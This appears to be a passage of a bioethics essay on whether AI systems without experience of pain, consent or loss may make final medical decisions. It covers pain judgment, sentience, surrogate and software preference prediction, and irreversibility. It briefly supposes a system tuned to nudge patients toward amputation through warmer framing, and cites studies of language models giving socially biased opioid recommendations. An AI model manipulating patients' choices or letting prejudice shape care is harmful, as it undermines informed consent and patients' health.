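A few people are born unable to feel physical pain. Suppose one of them becomes a surgeon. Véliz writes that experiential knowledge of pain is necessary to understand what it means to inflict it, and by that standard the surgeon does not understand what she does to her patients. Few people would take away her licence for that reason. A defender of Véliz's view could reply that the surgeon has known fear, grief and nausea, and that these teach her enough about what suffering is like. That reply is reasonable, but it changes premise 3a into a claim about suffering in general. Semler's view does not need this change, because the surgeon can learn about pain from people who feel it.

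*Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger et al., 2006) provides some evidence about how a surgeon who cannot feel pain might do. It reports tests of 12 people with congenital insensitivity to pain. Given only verbal descriptions of injuries, they estimated the pain much as other people did, and they were about as likely to recognize pain in a face. But when they watched videos of injuries without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction, they rated the pain lower than the comparison group did, and their ratings varied more. Those with more emotional empathy gave higher ratings. Personal experience of pain seems to help most when the sufferer shows no sign of it, which can happen with a patient who is sedated or cannot speak. However, the group was very small, and none of its members was treating anyone.

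A clinician who feels pain but has no empathy also poses a problem for premise 3a, because he has the experience it requires and might still be indifferent to his patients. Véliz considers psychopaths, who can discuss moral arguments without being moved by them. She replies that sentience is necessary for moral agency but may not be sufficient, and that empathy and guilt may also be required. She also cites research linking callousness to a high tolerance for pain, which suggests that psychopaths may feel less than other people.

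Semler distinguishes cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what another person feels, from affective empathy, feeling it with them. She argues that the first is enough for moral agency. On her view, psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or their trouble may lie in faulty reasoning and poor self-control. Medicine gives her some support, since a surgeon who felt every incision with his patient could hardly operate. Jean Decety and colleagues (2010) recorded brain activity in physicians and a comparison group as they watched skin being pricked by a needle or touched with a cotton bud. Only the comparison group's brains responded differently to the two. The recordings cannot show whether the physicians' response is a useful adaptation to the job or makes them slower to notice pain.

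Some patients have pain that none of their clinicians has felt. If the woman loses her leg, she may later feel pain in the missing foot, as many amputees do. On Véliz's view, her surgeon's experience of ordinary pain helps him begin to understand hers, though the two are very different. Semler's example of sadness and depression applies here, because a surgeon who thinks of his own broken ankle may be confident that he understands her pain and be wrong. On either view, he should ask her what the pain is like.

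Writers on nursing and care doubt that software can take over conversations with patients. Ulrich, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Moral Agency Mean for Nurses*, describe an intake interview in which a nurse uses gestures, words and eye contact to acknowledge a patient's strengths, limitations and fears. They argue that this exchange requires empathy and shared understanding, and that AI cannot replace it. They cite Véliz as one reason for not treating AI systems as moral agents. Wagner (2026), in *Why care resists coding*, describes a patient at home after a hospital stay who receives automated questions about pain and fever. He accepts that the software may catch a warning sign, but argues that a professional could interpret an ambiguous answer, notice what the patient has not said and be held responsible for the response.

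Wagner also reports an experiment in which Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues randomly assigned patients to read about in-person care, care by AI with a physician overseeing it, or care by AI alone. Those who read about care by AI alone expressed less trust and satisfaction and were less willing to return. This is evidence about what patients want from care, but it does not show that a clinician who can feel pain judges patients' pain more accurately.

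### Who judges pain more accurately

Researchers can test a practical form of Premise 3a. If feeling pain helps people understand it, clinicians should be fairly good at judging it in others, but often they are not. *Professionals underestimate patients' pain* (Seers et al., 2018) reviewed 80 studies that compared professionals' ratings with patients' own. Professionals gave lower ratings than patients in roughly three quarters of the studies, and the gap tended to be wider when the pain was severe.

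False beliefs can make these errors unequal across racial groups. *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (Hoffman et al., 2016) surveyed 222 white medical students and residents in the United States about 15 statements on biological differences between Black and white people, 11 of which were false. About half the participants thought at least one false statement was possibly, probably or definitely true. Forty percent of first-year students and 25% of residents thought it at least possibly true that Black people have thicker skin than white people.

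The participants then read two invented cases, one about a Black patient and one about a white patient, with a kidney stone or a broken leg. They rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a treatment. Those who accepted more of the false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain lower than the white patient's and recommended less accurate treatment for the Black patient. Those who accepted few or none showed no racial bias in their treatment recommendations. Presumably all the participants could feel pain, so that ability did not prevent these errors. However, the study used written cases, and a clinician facing a person in pain might respond differently.

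Software that feels nothing can sometimes find pain that a standard medical measure misses. Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, studied X-rays from 4,172 people who had or were at risk of knee osteoarthritis. Black patients reported more knee pain than other patients, even when radiologists had graded the damage as equally severe. One possible explanation was stress or some other factor outside the knee.

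Pierson and her colleagues trained an algorithm to predict each patient's reported pain from a knee X-ray, rather than the radiologist's grade. In patients whose data was not used in training, the radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the gap in pain between Black patients and others, and the algorithm's predictions accounted for 43%. Some of the unexplained pain therefore had signs on the X-ray that the grading system, which dates from the 1950s, did not capture. This could affect treatment, because surgeons use the grades when deciding who should get a knee replacement.

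Pierson and her colleagues compared the algorithm with a grading scale, not with radiologists' guesses about how much each patient hurt, so the study does not show that software estimates pain better than people do. The algorithm also learned from thousands of patients' reports of their own pain. The result is evidence that a decision-maker does not need to feel pain but should learn from people who do.

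Language models learn mostly from what people have written, which includes the false beliefs that Hoffman and her colleagues recorded. Two studies from 2025 reached different results. In *Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations for pain management*, Cameron Young and colleagues made 480 versions of 40 real hospital cases by changing only the patient's race or ethnicity and sex. They gave each version to GPT-4 and Gemini. Neither trait affected how severe the models rated the pain or which opioids they recommended.

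Mahmud Omar and colleagues, in the preprint *LLM-Guided Pain Management*, tested ten models on 1,000 invented cases of acute pain. They presented each case in 34 versions that differed only in the patient's social description, and collected 3.4 million responses. The models often recommended more or stronger opioids for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, while also rating them as high risk. They also rated patients described as poor or unemployed as high risk, but recommended opioids for them less often. The clinical details were identical, so neither pattern had a medical basis.

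Young's study was much smaller and could have missed modest differences, and it did not vary income or housing. Researchers worry that human clinicians undertreat Black patients' pain. In Omar's study the models tended to give Black patients more opioids, but too much of an opioid can also do harm. Companies have since replaced many of the models in both studies, so the results may not apply to current ones. Neither study is evidence that a model without feelings is free of prejudice about other people's pain.

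Having felt pain is a poor predictor of who will judge it well, and this is the main lesson for the practical form of premise 3a. Clinicians who have felt pain underestimate it in others, and a program that has not felt it can learn from the reports of people who have. The best evidence that having felt pain helps is Danziger's small study, which concerns cases in which the sufferer gives no report or sign of pain.

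### Whether AI systems feel anything

The argument also depends on premise 1, that present AI systems have no such experience. Véliz admitted in 2021 that she could not prove that algorithms lack it, but said the same was true of rocks. She put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that algorithms feel. Many writers on medicine still treat the matter as settled. Ulrich and colleagues, for instance, state that current systems lack sentience.

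Researchers on consciousness are more divided. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) reports that scientists increasingly take seriously the possibility that AI systems might soon be sentient. The British neuroscientist Anil Seth, a prominent sceptic, argues that consciousness is inseparable from life and that complex computation alone will not produce it (Gardels, 2026, *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*). Véliz similarly suggested that feeling may depend on a body with a beating heart and changing blood pressure. According to the critical essay *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, even Seth leaves room for a conscious machine that is "in some relevant sense alive".

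Techno-Science's *Conscious AI* describes the work of a Cambridge philosopher who thinks agnosticism about AI consciousness is the only justifiable position. He argues that nobody knows enough about what consciousness is, and that a reliable test for it in machines may stay out of reach indefinitely. Premise 3a requires sentience, not only consciousness, but *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) suggests that the two may tend to go together in AI agents. An agent has to evaluate actions and situations, and if those evaluations were conscious, they might well feel good or bad.

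Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that AI agents could have wellbeing without consciousness, for example by having desires that events can satisfy. Veit replies in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* that their arguments fail. If Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were right, a system could have a stake in what happens without being sentient, but that would not be enough for it to understand what a patient stands to lose.

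Doubt about premise 1 weakens the argument but does not reverse it. Suppose, for illustration, that a hospital's ethics committee thinks there is a 5% chance that its system is sentient. If premise 3a is correct, there is at least a 95% chance that the system lacks something a decision-maker must have. A 5% chance of sentience would hardly qualify it to decide. Even proof of sentience would not be enough, because the system might feel something like satisfaction when it completed a task but have no idea what it is like to be wounded or to lose a limb.

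Uncertainty is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to turn premise 3a into a rule. A regulator can check how often a system's patients die or lose a leg, but has no accepted test for whether the system feels pain. A rule that only sentient beings may decide would therefore exclude every machine until such a test existed, including any that were sentient. Supporters might accept that as a reasonable precaution, but they would then be relying on a judgement about who should bear the risk of error. Some of that risk would fall on patients who might have done better under the machine.

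If the evidence for sentience did become strong, a hospital that accepted premise 3a might have its first machine candidate for making final decisions, but it would also have to ask whether it could rightly own the system, keep it working day and night, or switch it off. Many philosophers think that a being that can suffer matters morally for its own sake. Ulrich and colleagues describe a proposal to extend moral consideration, within five years, to AI systems with at least a 0.1% chance of being conscious.

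## Consent and whose authority it expresses

A system that feels no pain can still ask the woman with the infected foot how much risk she would take to keep her leg. Her answer gives the hospital information about her values. Her consent to an operation, or her refusal, also changes what the surgeons may do. Cutting off someone's leg is normally a serious assault, but consent makes it a permitted treatment. *The Moral Magic of Consent* (Hurd, 1996) takes its title from this power.

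Treating a patient without consent can wrong them even if the treatment succeeds. In Mohr v. Williams (1905), a patient agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon found that her left ear was in worse condition and operated on it instead. The operation succeeded, but the Minnesota Supreme Court treated it as an assault because she had not agreed to it. A more accurate surgeon or machine would have wronged her in the same way.

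Informed consent has four main elements. The patient must have capacity, meaning she can understand the choice and make a decision. She must be told what matters to that choice, including the risks and alternatives. She must understand what she is told, and choose voluntarily, without coercion or manipulation. The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose list appears in an encyclopedia entry on *Informed Consent*, also distinguish the patient's decision from her authorization. A patient who says amputation is probably sensible has agreed with a recommendation but has not yet authorized the operation.

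According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent replaced an ethos of trust in physicians' decisions during the 20th century. That trust often rested on the assumption that "doctor knows best". One reason for the change is that people usually know their own goals and values best, so they tend to do better when they decide for themselves. The other reason is that the body belongs to the patient. *High-reward, high-risk technologies?* (Corfmat, Martineau and Régis, 2025) traces the consent rules of many Western countries to the principle of autonomy and the inviolability of the person.

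If software ever predicts what is good for a patient better than she can, the practical reason would favour letting the software decide. The second reason would still favour letting her decide, because her leg belongs to her even if others know more about it.

### What it means for AI to lack experience of consent

Under premise 1, present AI systems have no experience of consenting or refusing. People can mean several things by this, each with different consequences for who should decide.

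They may mean that an AI system has no body, so nobody has ever had to ask its permission before touching it. A surgeon has a body, which may help him understand why a patient would be angry about a successful operation on the wrong ear, but it gives him no authority over her ear. He needs her permission as much as the software does, even if he has been a patient many times himself.

They may also mean that nobody wrongs an AI system by overriding it. Surgeons who ignore the woman's refusal wrong her, but she wrongs nobody if she ignores the system's recommendation, at least while premise 1 is true. This is a good reason to let people overrule the system freely, but a weak reason to stop it from deciding until they do, because someone who decides on a patient's behalf has that power for the patient's sake and doesn't need a personal stake in being obeyed.

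The third possibility is that an AI system cannot obtain valid consent from others, and this one does bear on authority. If the woman's consent is invalid, the amputation wrongs her even if it turns out well. Someone has to judge whether fever has affected her reasoning, whether she has understood that the loss is permanent, and whether her son is pushing her towards the quicker option. A system that misses these things should not take consent.

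But this is a claim about skill, and researchers could test it. A nurse could also take consent in a hospital where software selects the treatment. The software does not have to be a party to the agreement, because when the woman signs, she gives permission to the hospital and to the people who will operate.

Manipulation is harder to detect than a missing fact. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 articles, lists subtle manipulation of health choices among the threats to consent. If a company tuned its system to keep operating theatres full, the system could describe both options accurately to every patient in the woman's position, but always present amputation first and in warmer language. Each disclosure would look adequate by itself, so someone would have to compare many conversations to see the pattern.

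Some writers think that opacity alone makes consent doubtful. Giacobello (2025), in *Informed consent and bioethical advances in clinical settings*, argues that physicians cannot properly explain a decision to a patient when they cannot access the logic of the software behind it. This view seems too strict as a general rule, because patients validly consent to general anaesthetics even though scientists do not fully understand how these drugs cause unconsciousness.

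According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a person must understand what she is authorizing, but she need not understand how the decision-maker works. The woman does need to know the system's objective. If it ranks treatments only by survival after one year, its recommendation doesn't take her stairs into account, and she needs to be told this to give the recommendation the right weight.

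### Handing the last word to someone else

Consent to an intervention permits a particular act, such as amputation below the knee, while consent to a decider lets someone else choose the act. The woman can give either without the other. She could agree to the amputation without knowing that software proposed it, or she could tell her surgeon to do whatever he thinks best once he has seen the artery. A patient who accepts a defibrillator gives both kinds of consent, because she permits the implant and lets the device decide whether to give each later shock.

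Surgery under anaesthesia often involves this kind of handover. Suppose the woman chooses to have the surgeon try to restore her blood supply. Beforehand, he asks what he should do if he finds the tissue already dead, and she agrees that he may amputate below the knee but not above it. While she is unconscious, he makes the final decision within the limits she set.

Patients also hand over decisions while they are awake. Some do not want to hear the odds and ask the doctor to choose. If a capable adult may do this, she is using her own authority, and consent alone does not explain why she could not name an AI system instead. The surgeon gets his authority from her, whether or not he has ever consented to an operation himself.

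A surgeon does have an advantage when something happens that the patient did not foresee. If he finds a tumour behind her knee that her instructions don't cover, he should finish the agreed operation and ask her when she wakes, unless the tumour threatens her life. Any delegate needs to recognize when a case has gone beyond its instructions. The mandatory stops in Utah's acne pilot are a simple version of this, but they work only for complications someone listed in advance.

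The scope of the handover matters for the same reason. The admission form in the second hospital covers any treatment the system selects, so a patient who signs it cannot know whether she is risking a rash or the loss of a leg. A valid form would name the decision, the options open to the system and the goal it serves. It would also have to address software updates. Doctronic's co-founder talks about tuning its system to approve more renewals, which would change the decision-maker. A patient who accepted the cautious version has not clearly accepted the new one, and the company should ask her again if the change affects how the system would treat her.

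The patient must also have a real alternative. A hospital that treats only patients who accept its software is pressuring them to accept it. The case is less clear when no physician is available, as may be true for some of the Utah adults without a primary care provider. Consent can be valid even when every option is poor, as it is for many cancer patients. But if most people without access to a physician accept the software, the state should not treat that as proof that they prefer it.

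Finally, she needs to be able to withdraw her consent in time. In the second hospital, the woman could object when the porters came for her, but by then the system would already have stopped her antibiotics. Under anaesthesia she cannot withdraw at all, whoever is deciding, but she could ask beforehand for a named person in the theatre to have the power to stop the system on her behalf.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already allows something similar. It restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, but one exception is when the person explicitly consents. Someone who consents can still contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Corfmat and colleagues warn that human review can be difficult, because people can't always fully understand the reasoning behind an automated decision.

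If a patient validly hands a decision to an AI system, she can no longer complain that someone else decided for her, but her consent does not make the system a competent or lawful decision-maker. Similarly, she could not authorize an unlicensed neighbour to take out her appendix by signing even a clearly worded form.

### When the patient cannot choose

Suppose the infection spreads and the woman becomes delirious before she has decided. In many Western countries, clinicians would first look for an advance directive, a document setting out her wishes. If she had none, her son would act as her surrogate and apply substituted judgment, which means choosing what she would have chosen. If he knew too little about her wishes, he would choose what was best for her.

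*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* reports that at least 70% of deaths in US intensive care units follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and that only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves. David Wendler, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, estimates that about 20% of people have named a surrogate to decide for them (cited in Kusterbeck). When a patient has not named one, clinicians usually turn to the next of kin.

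Researchers test surrogates' accuracy by asking patients what they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and separately asking each surrogate to predict the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) combined 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing treatment preferences beforehand did not improve accuracy.

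*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review of dementia research, reported similar results, with a median agreement rate of 71% and a range from 33% to 100%. One of the older studies in the review found that surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were more accurate, so the evidence on prior conversations is not entirely negative.

Even these percentages can overstate how well surrogates know what patients want. *Informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* (2013) asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and the surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who answered yes for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. The study's kappa statistic, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect, 0 is no better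 than chance), was only 0.18.

Surrogates have aims other than substituted judgment, which may explain some of their wrong predictions. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. NBER's *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients* (2024) summarizes a survey experiment in which 72% of respondents thought a surrogate should choose life-extending care for a physically impaired patient whose wishes were unknown, and 23% still thought so when the patient preferred comfort care. That 23% presumably knew what the patient wanted and gave more weight to something else.

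### Software that predicts a patient's wishes

A simple rule can predict patients' treatment preferences about as accurately as their surrogates can. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) based a rule on opinion surveys showing that most Americans would refuse life-saving treatment if it left them permanently unable to reason, remember or communicate. The rule predicted that a patient would want treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of regaining those abilities, and would otherwise refuse it. It matched patients' stated preferences in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates matched them in 78.4% of the same cases.

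The rule used no information about the individual. The scenarios were probably easier than average, since the surrogates also did better than their usual 68%. Because the rule gives everyone the majority's answer, it always fails people who would want to stay alive in a permanent coma, perhaps for religious reasons.

In 2014, Wendler and Annette Rid proposed a more detailed patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) explains that researchers would survey large numbers of people about their circumstances, their values and the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of people similar to an incapacitated patient to estimate what she would probably choose. Critics objected that this treats the patient as a member of a group, when respecting her autonomy requires attention to her own reasons.

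To answer that objection, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) propose a personalized version in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They would adapt a language model to material written by or about a patient so that it simulates her values. They have not yet completed and tested a detailed prototype.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), the nearest real test, used simpler machine learning and data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of ageing. It tested three models, one built from demographic data, one from data likely to be in medical records, and one from richer information about each person's preferences. All three predicted whether a participant would want resuscitation after cardiac arrest more accurately than the participant's partner did. The best accuracy was only 70.6%, and the test covered a single yes-or-no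 question, which is much simpler than deciding whether to lose a leg for a seven-percentage-point better chance of survival.

Language models have had similar scores. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, Gonzalez, Reed and Ozdemir gave GPT-4 some of a patient's choices between two cancer treatments and asked it to predict the others. The treatments differed in survival, health limitations and cost. The researchers derived the 50 synthetic patients from real patients' choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng reports an average accuracy of 70.5% for GPT-4. In one experiment the model reached 53% after five sample questions and 64% after ten, and then levelled off. Newer models may do better, but the woman would still have to answer a series of questions before she became delirious.

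Nobody can fully check these predictions. Earp and colleagues point out that a patient who dies cannot confirm that the decision was right, and one who recovers may have changed her mind because of the illness. Preferences also change without such an illness. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. These problems limit both surrogates and software, so the useful comparison is how well each predicts competent people's answers to the same questions.

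Marchegiani makes another criticism in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026), arguing that if the woman's messages reveal what she wanted, her family can read them directly, with more context than a model's prediction would give. If they do not, a personalized model has little to base its prediction on. Marchegiani underestimates how long it takes to read ten years of messages during an emergency. Still, the argument suggests that software that finds the relevant message and shows it to her son would be more useful than software that gives him a percentage.

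### Why a correct prediction is not a choice

Even if the software correctly predicts that the delirious woman would have refused amputation, she has not actually refused it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin similarly wrote that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides substituted judgment into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that clinicians should act on that decision. Better software can help only with the factual question.

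If her son predicts that she would have refused, he has not obtained her refusal either, and by the usual figures he is about as likely to be wrong as the software. Surrogates therefore need some other source of authority, which might be their relationship with the patient or the fact that she appointed them. An appointment is a real choice by the patient about who decides, even if she never considered the treatment in question.

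Shalowitz and colleagues suggested that people could state in an advance directive whether they want a surrogate or software that predicts their wishes to decide for them. Earp and colleagues welcome another proposal, in which the software drafts an advance directive while the patient is still well. She could correct any wrong predictions in a few minutes and then approve the draft, so the directive would express her own decision.

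Most patients have done neither. Starke and Jox, ethicists who helped to build the Swiss predictor, argue that respecting these patients' autonomy requires someone to understand and apply their own reasons, which takes a shared history with them. Earp and colleagues reply that whether software can understand a person's reasons depends on what counts as understanding, and that some preferences do not come from reasoning. Starke and Jox's argument gives the son a better claim than the software, but also a better claim than a court-appointed guardian who has never met his mother, and few people think such guardians should never decide.

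Families and patients may want different things from a predictor. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports that 21 of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed supported the idea. The other five would not use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Many of the surrogates thought that they, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made, and some feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care. Earlier research found strong support for predictors among patients, most of whom cared more about getting the treatment they would have wanted than about sparing their families stress.

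A predictor that officially only advises could also end up deciding. If staff believe the software is right more often than relatives are, the woman's son will have to justify himself whenever he disagrees with it, and he may find it easier to go along. But a son who agonizes over whether he has guessed correctly may be glad of a second opinion.

### What patients should know about the AI

A patient can consent to an AI system making the final decision only if she knows that it will. Brown and Yamoah (2026) argue in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* that patients in sub-Saharan Africa often do not know this. In tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, software can classify a chest X-ray without a radiologist checking the result. They write that the patients do not learn that an AI system read their X-ray or how often it makes mistakes, and have no formal way to ask for a clinician to verify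 the result. A patient whom the software wrongly clears may go home with active tuberculosis.

Their account relies on published studies and deployment guides, not patient interviews, and they acknowledge that nobody has systematically studied what patients in the region understand about these systems. They propose that patients should know when an autonomous system is acting on them and be able to get a human to override it. Explanations should also suit local languages and levels of literacy. Where radiologists are scarce, patients who ask for a human check may wait a long time, and a clinic would have to tell them that too.

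The duty is less clear when AI only assists. Surgeons do not list every laboratory analyser and reference book behind their advice, and a patient might reasonably see a risk calculator the same way. But the woman would probably want to know if her surgeon had preferred antibiotics until the system recommended amputation. One workable test is whether knowing about the AI could change her decision. By that test, a hospital should disclose software that changed the recommendation, but not necessarily software that sharpens an image. Some laws go further for particular uses. Quebec, for example, gives people a right to know when an organization uses profiling techniques on them (Corfmat et al.).

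If an AI system makes the final decision, a useful disclosure would tell the patient the system's error rate in patients like her, the system's goal, and how she can have a person decide instead. Xie and colleagues found similar proposals in the articles they reviewed, including summaries written for patients and a clinician to put the system's recommendations in context. A long form containing all of this would still not meet the requirement of understanding if nobody read it.

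Surveys suggest that people's willingness to accept AI in their own care depends on the task. In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 US adults, 65% said they would want AI used in their skin cancer screening, 40% would want an AI-driven robot used in their surgery, and 31% would want AI to help decide how much pain medicine they got after an operation. The survey took place about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so opinions may have changed a good deal. It also asked about AI taking part in care, not about AI making the final decision.

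Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues' finding of lower trust in care by AI alone bears more directly on that issue, but their participants were responding to written descriptions. Someone who has waited four months for an appointment might answer differently.

*Redistributing Voice and Responsibility* (Sim and Choo, 2026) discusses research in which participants tried prototypes of AI agents that would represent their wishes if they could no longer speak for themselves. The participants asked whether an agent would make their decision or the right decision. They were wary of systems that seemed to refine or reinterpret what they had said, and they preferred agents with a clearly limited role. The research was qualitative, so it cannot show how common these concerns are, but it suggests that some patients would accept software that carries out their instructions and reject the same software if it started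 to improve on them.

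## What irreversible harm changes

Irreversible harm is a loss that no later act can undo or compensate for. A patient who regrets agreeing to a drug can usually stop taking it, but the woman with the infected foot cannot withdraw her consent to an amputation once the surgeon has cut through the bone. Two separate arguments against AI authority rely on this kind of harm. The first is that a decision-maker that cannot suffer an irreversible loss should not impose one on others. The second is that an irreversible choice removes the chance to correct a mistake. The second argument is much stronger, but it applies to surgeons as well as to software.

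### Permanent, severe and unlikely harm

Whether a harm is permanent is separate from how severe or how likely it is. A patient with pneumonia may spend three weeks on a ventilator and recover completely. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the loss of a wisdom tooth as an example of permanent harm that is not severe. Death from general anaesthesia is irreversible, but it is very rare in healthy patients.

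Jonathan Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, asks whether the patient's condition can still change. He sets aside the literal sense in which every loss is irreversible because lost time cannot be recovered. He also distinguishes conditions that somebody can end at will from those, such as a cold, that will pass but that nobody can end at will.

Pugh writes about deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses into the brain, often to treat Parkinson's disease. He accepts that the treatment is only partly reversible, because the electrodes can scar brain tissue and years of stimulation may cause lasting changes in the brain. But many of its effects stop when the current stops, unlike the effects of older operations that destroy a small area of the brain.

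He describes a man with Parkinson's disease whom the stimulation made manic and mentally incompetent. Without it, the man could think clearly but was so disabled that he needed a nursing home. While it was off, he had the capacity to decide, and he chose to have it turned back on and live in a psychiatric ward. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, argue that clinicians should use the ability to switch the stimulation on and off to obtain more authentic preferences from patients. The woman can't try living without her leg before she decides, because an amputation can't be reversed.

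Some losses are irreversible even though money or further treatment can soften them. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) also counts losses as irreversible when something can be done but "it is not enough". If a hospital wrongly amputated the woman's leg, it could buy her a prosthesis and a ground-floor flat, but she would still have lost the leg.

The following ranking runs from the most easily repaired decision to the least.

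| Decision | What a later act can restore | What may stay lost |
|---|---|---|
| Missing one dose of a statin | The next dose restores the effect | Almost nothing |
| Amputation below the knee | A prosthesis restores some walking | The leg |
| Sterilisation | Surgery or IVF sometimes makes pregnancy possible | The chance to have children |
| Withdrawal of life support | Clinicians can restart it until the patient dies | The patient's life |
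| A gene edit passed on to descendants | Nothing removes it from people already born with it | The health of people who never agreed to it |

The order is open to dispute. Surgeons can sometimes reverse a sterilisation but can never regrow a leg, so those two would change places if physical permanence were all that mattered. Sterilisation ranks higher because a person who wanted children loses something money can't replace, though a person who asked for the operation may lose nothing she values. The gene edit comes last because an error in it can affect people not yet born, but a harmless edit is less bad than a death. Pugh suggests that the weight of a permanent effect depends on what it does to the patient's well-being, or perhaps on what the patient thinks of it. A system that ranked interventions by permanence alone would ignore both the patient's well-being and her view of the effect.

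### A decider with nothing to lose

The argument from having nothing to lose is common in the debate about autonomous weapons. In his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* to the United Nations, Christof Heyns wrote that such weapons may be unacceptable partly because robots should not have the power of life and death over human beings. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) quotes his reason, that machines "lack morality and mortality". Véliz's moral zombies lack morality in this sense. The appeal to mortality adds a different claim, that only someone who can die should decide whether others die.

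Lawyers have developed this argument further. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that people who judge others should be open to judgement themselves, as jurors are because they might one day stand trial. On their view, courts will be ready for robot jurors when there are robot defendants. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that this exchange of places makes mercy possible, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. They would leave some judgements to humans even if machines produced better results by every measure.

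The argument that whoever makes a medical decision must share the patient's loss would also bar surgeons from operating on other people. A surgeon who amputates a leg he could have saved does not lose a leg himself.

A weaker requirement is that the decider could suffer the same kind of loss. But that would, for no good reason, bar a surgeon who had already lost both legs from deciding on leg amputations and bar men from deciding on hysterectomies.

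A still weaker requirement is that the decider can permanently lose something, such as his life. Every surgeon meets it, and no present AI system does if premise 1 is true. But it's hard to see how the surgeon's mortality helps the woman. It might make him take permanent loss more seriously. Researchers could test this claim about understanding by comparing how often surgeons and software choose to amputate a leg that could have been saved. He might also fear losing his licence, but then the protection comes from accountability.

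The remaining idea is about equality. It matters that jurors live under the same law as the defendant because he cannot refuse their verdict. Most patients can refuse treatment, which already limits the power of whoever recommends it. Mercy also fits medicine poorly, since it means sparing someone a punishment he deserves, and the woman has done nothing to deserve an amputation.

The equality argument is stronger when the patient has no say, as when a court orders treatment or a hospital gives its last ventilator to one of two patients. Even then, a critic can reply that exchanging places is a means to fair treatment, and that a hospital might have other ways to ensure a machine treats patients fairly.

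### The value of being able to change course

The argument about mistakes has a formal version in economics. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers whether to log or preserve a redwood forest when nobody yet knows how much the forest will be worth. If a planner preserves the forest, she can still decide to log it after learning more, an option she would lose by logging it now. The paper concludes that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision should be "adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails" (quoted in Sunstein). The economist Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open "option value" or "quasi-option value".

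A medical example with invented numbers shows how large it can be. Suppose an operation does 10 units of good for a patient with a disease and 20 units of harm to a patient without it. A particular patient has a 75% chance of having the disease, and not operating counts as zero. A perfect test is available, but if she has the disease, waiting for the test reduces the operation's benefit by 1 unit.

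- Operating now is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5.
- Waiting for the test is worth 0.75 × (10 − 1) + 0.25 × 0 = 6.75.

The patient probably has the disease, and operating now would do more good than harm on average, but waiting for the test has more than twice the expected value. The test removes an expected loss of 5 from unnecessary surgery, while the delay reduces the expected benefit by only 0.75. If the delay reduced the operation's benefit by c units instead of 1, waiting would have an expected value of 0.75 × (10 − c), which falls below the 2.5 expected from operating now once c exceeds about 6.7. Operating at once is therefore the better choice only if the delay would destroy more than two thirds of the operation's benefit.

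Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. Let B₀ be the later benefit of leaving the patient alone, B₁ the later benefit of operating, and E an average weighted by probability:

option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

The first term is the value of choosing after learning the truth, and the second is the value of choosing the option that looks better on average without learning it. The difference is never negative, because someone who has the information can ignore it. In the example, the difference is 6.75 − 1.75 = 5, where 1.75 is what a late operation would be worth if the test revealed nothing. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, instead compares waiting with the best immediate choice, which gives 6.75 − 2.5 = 4.25.

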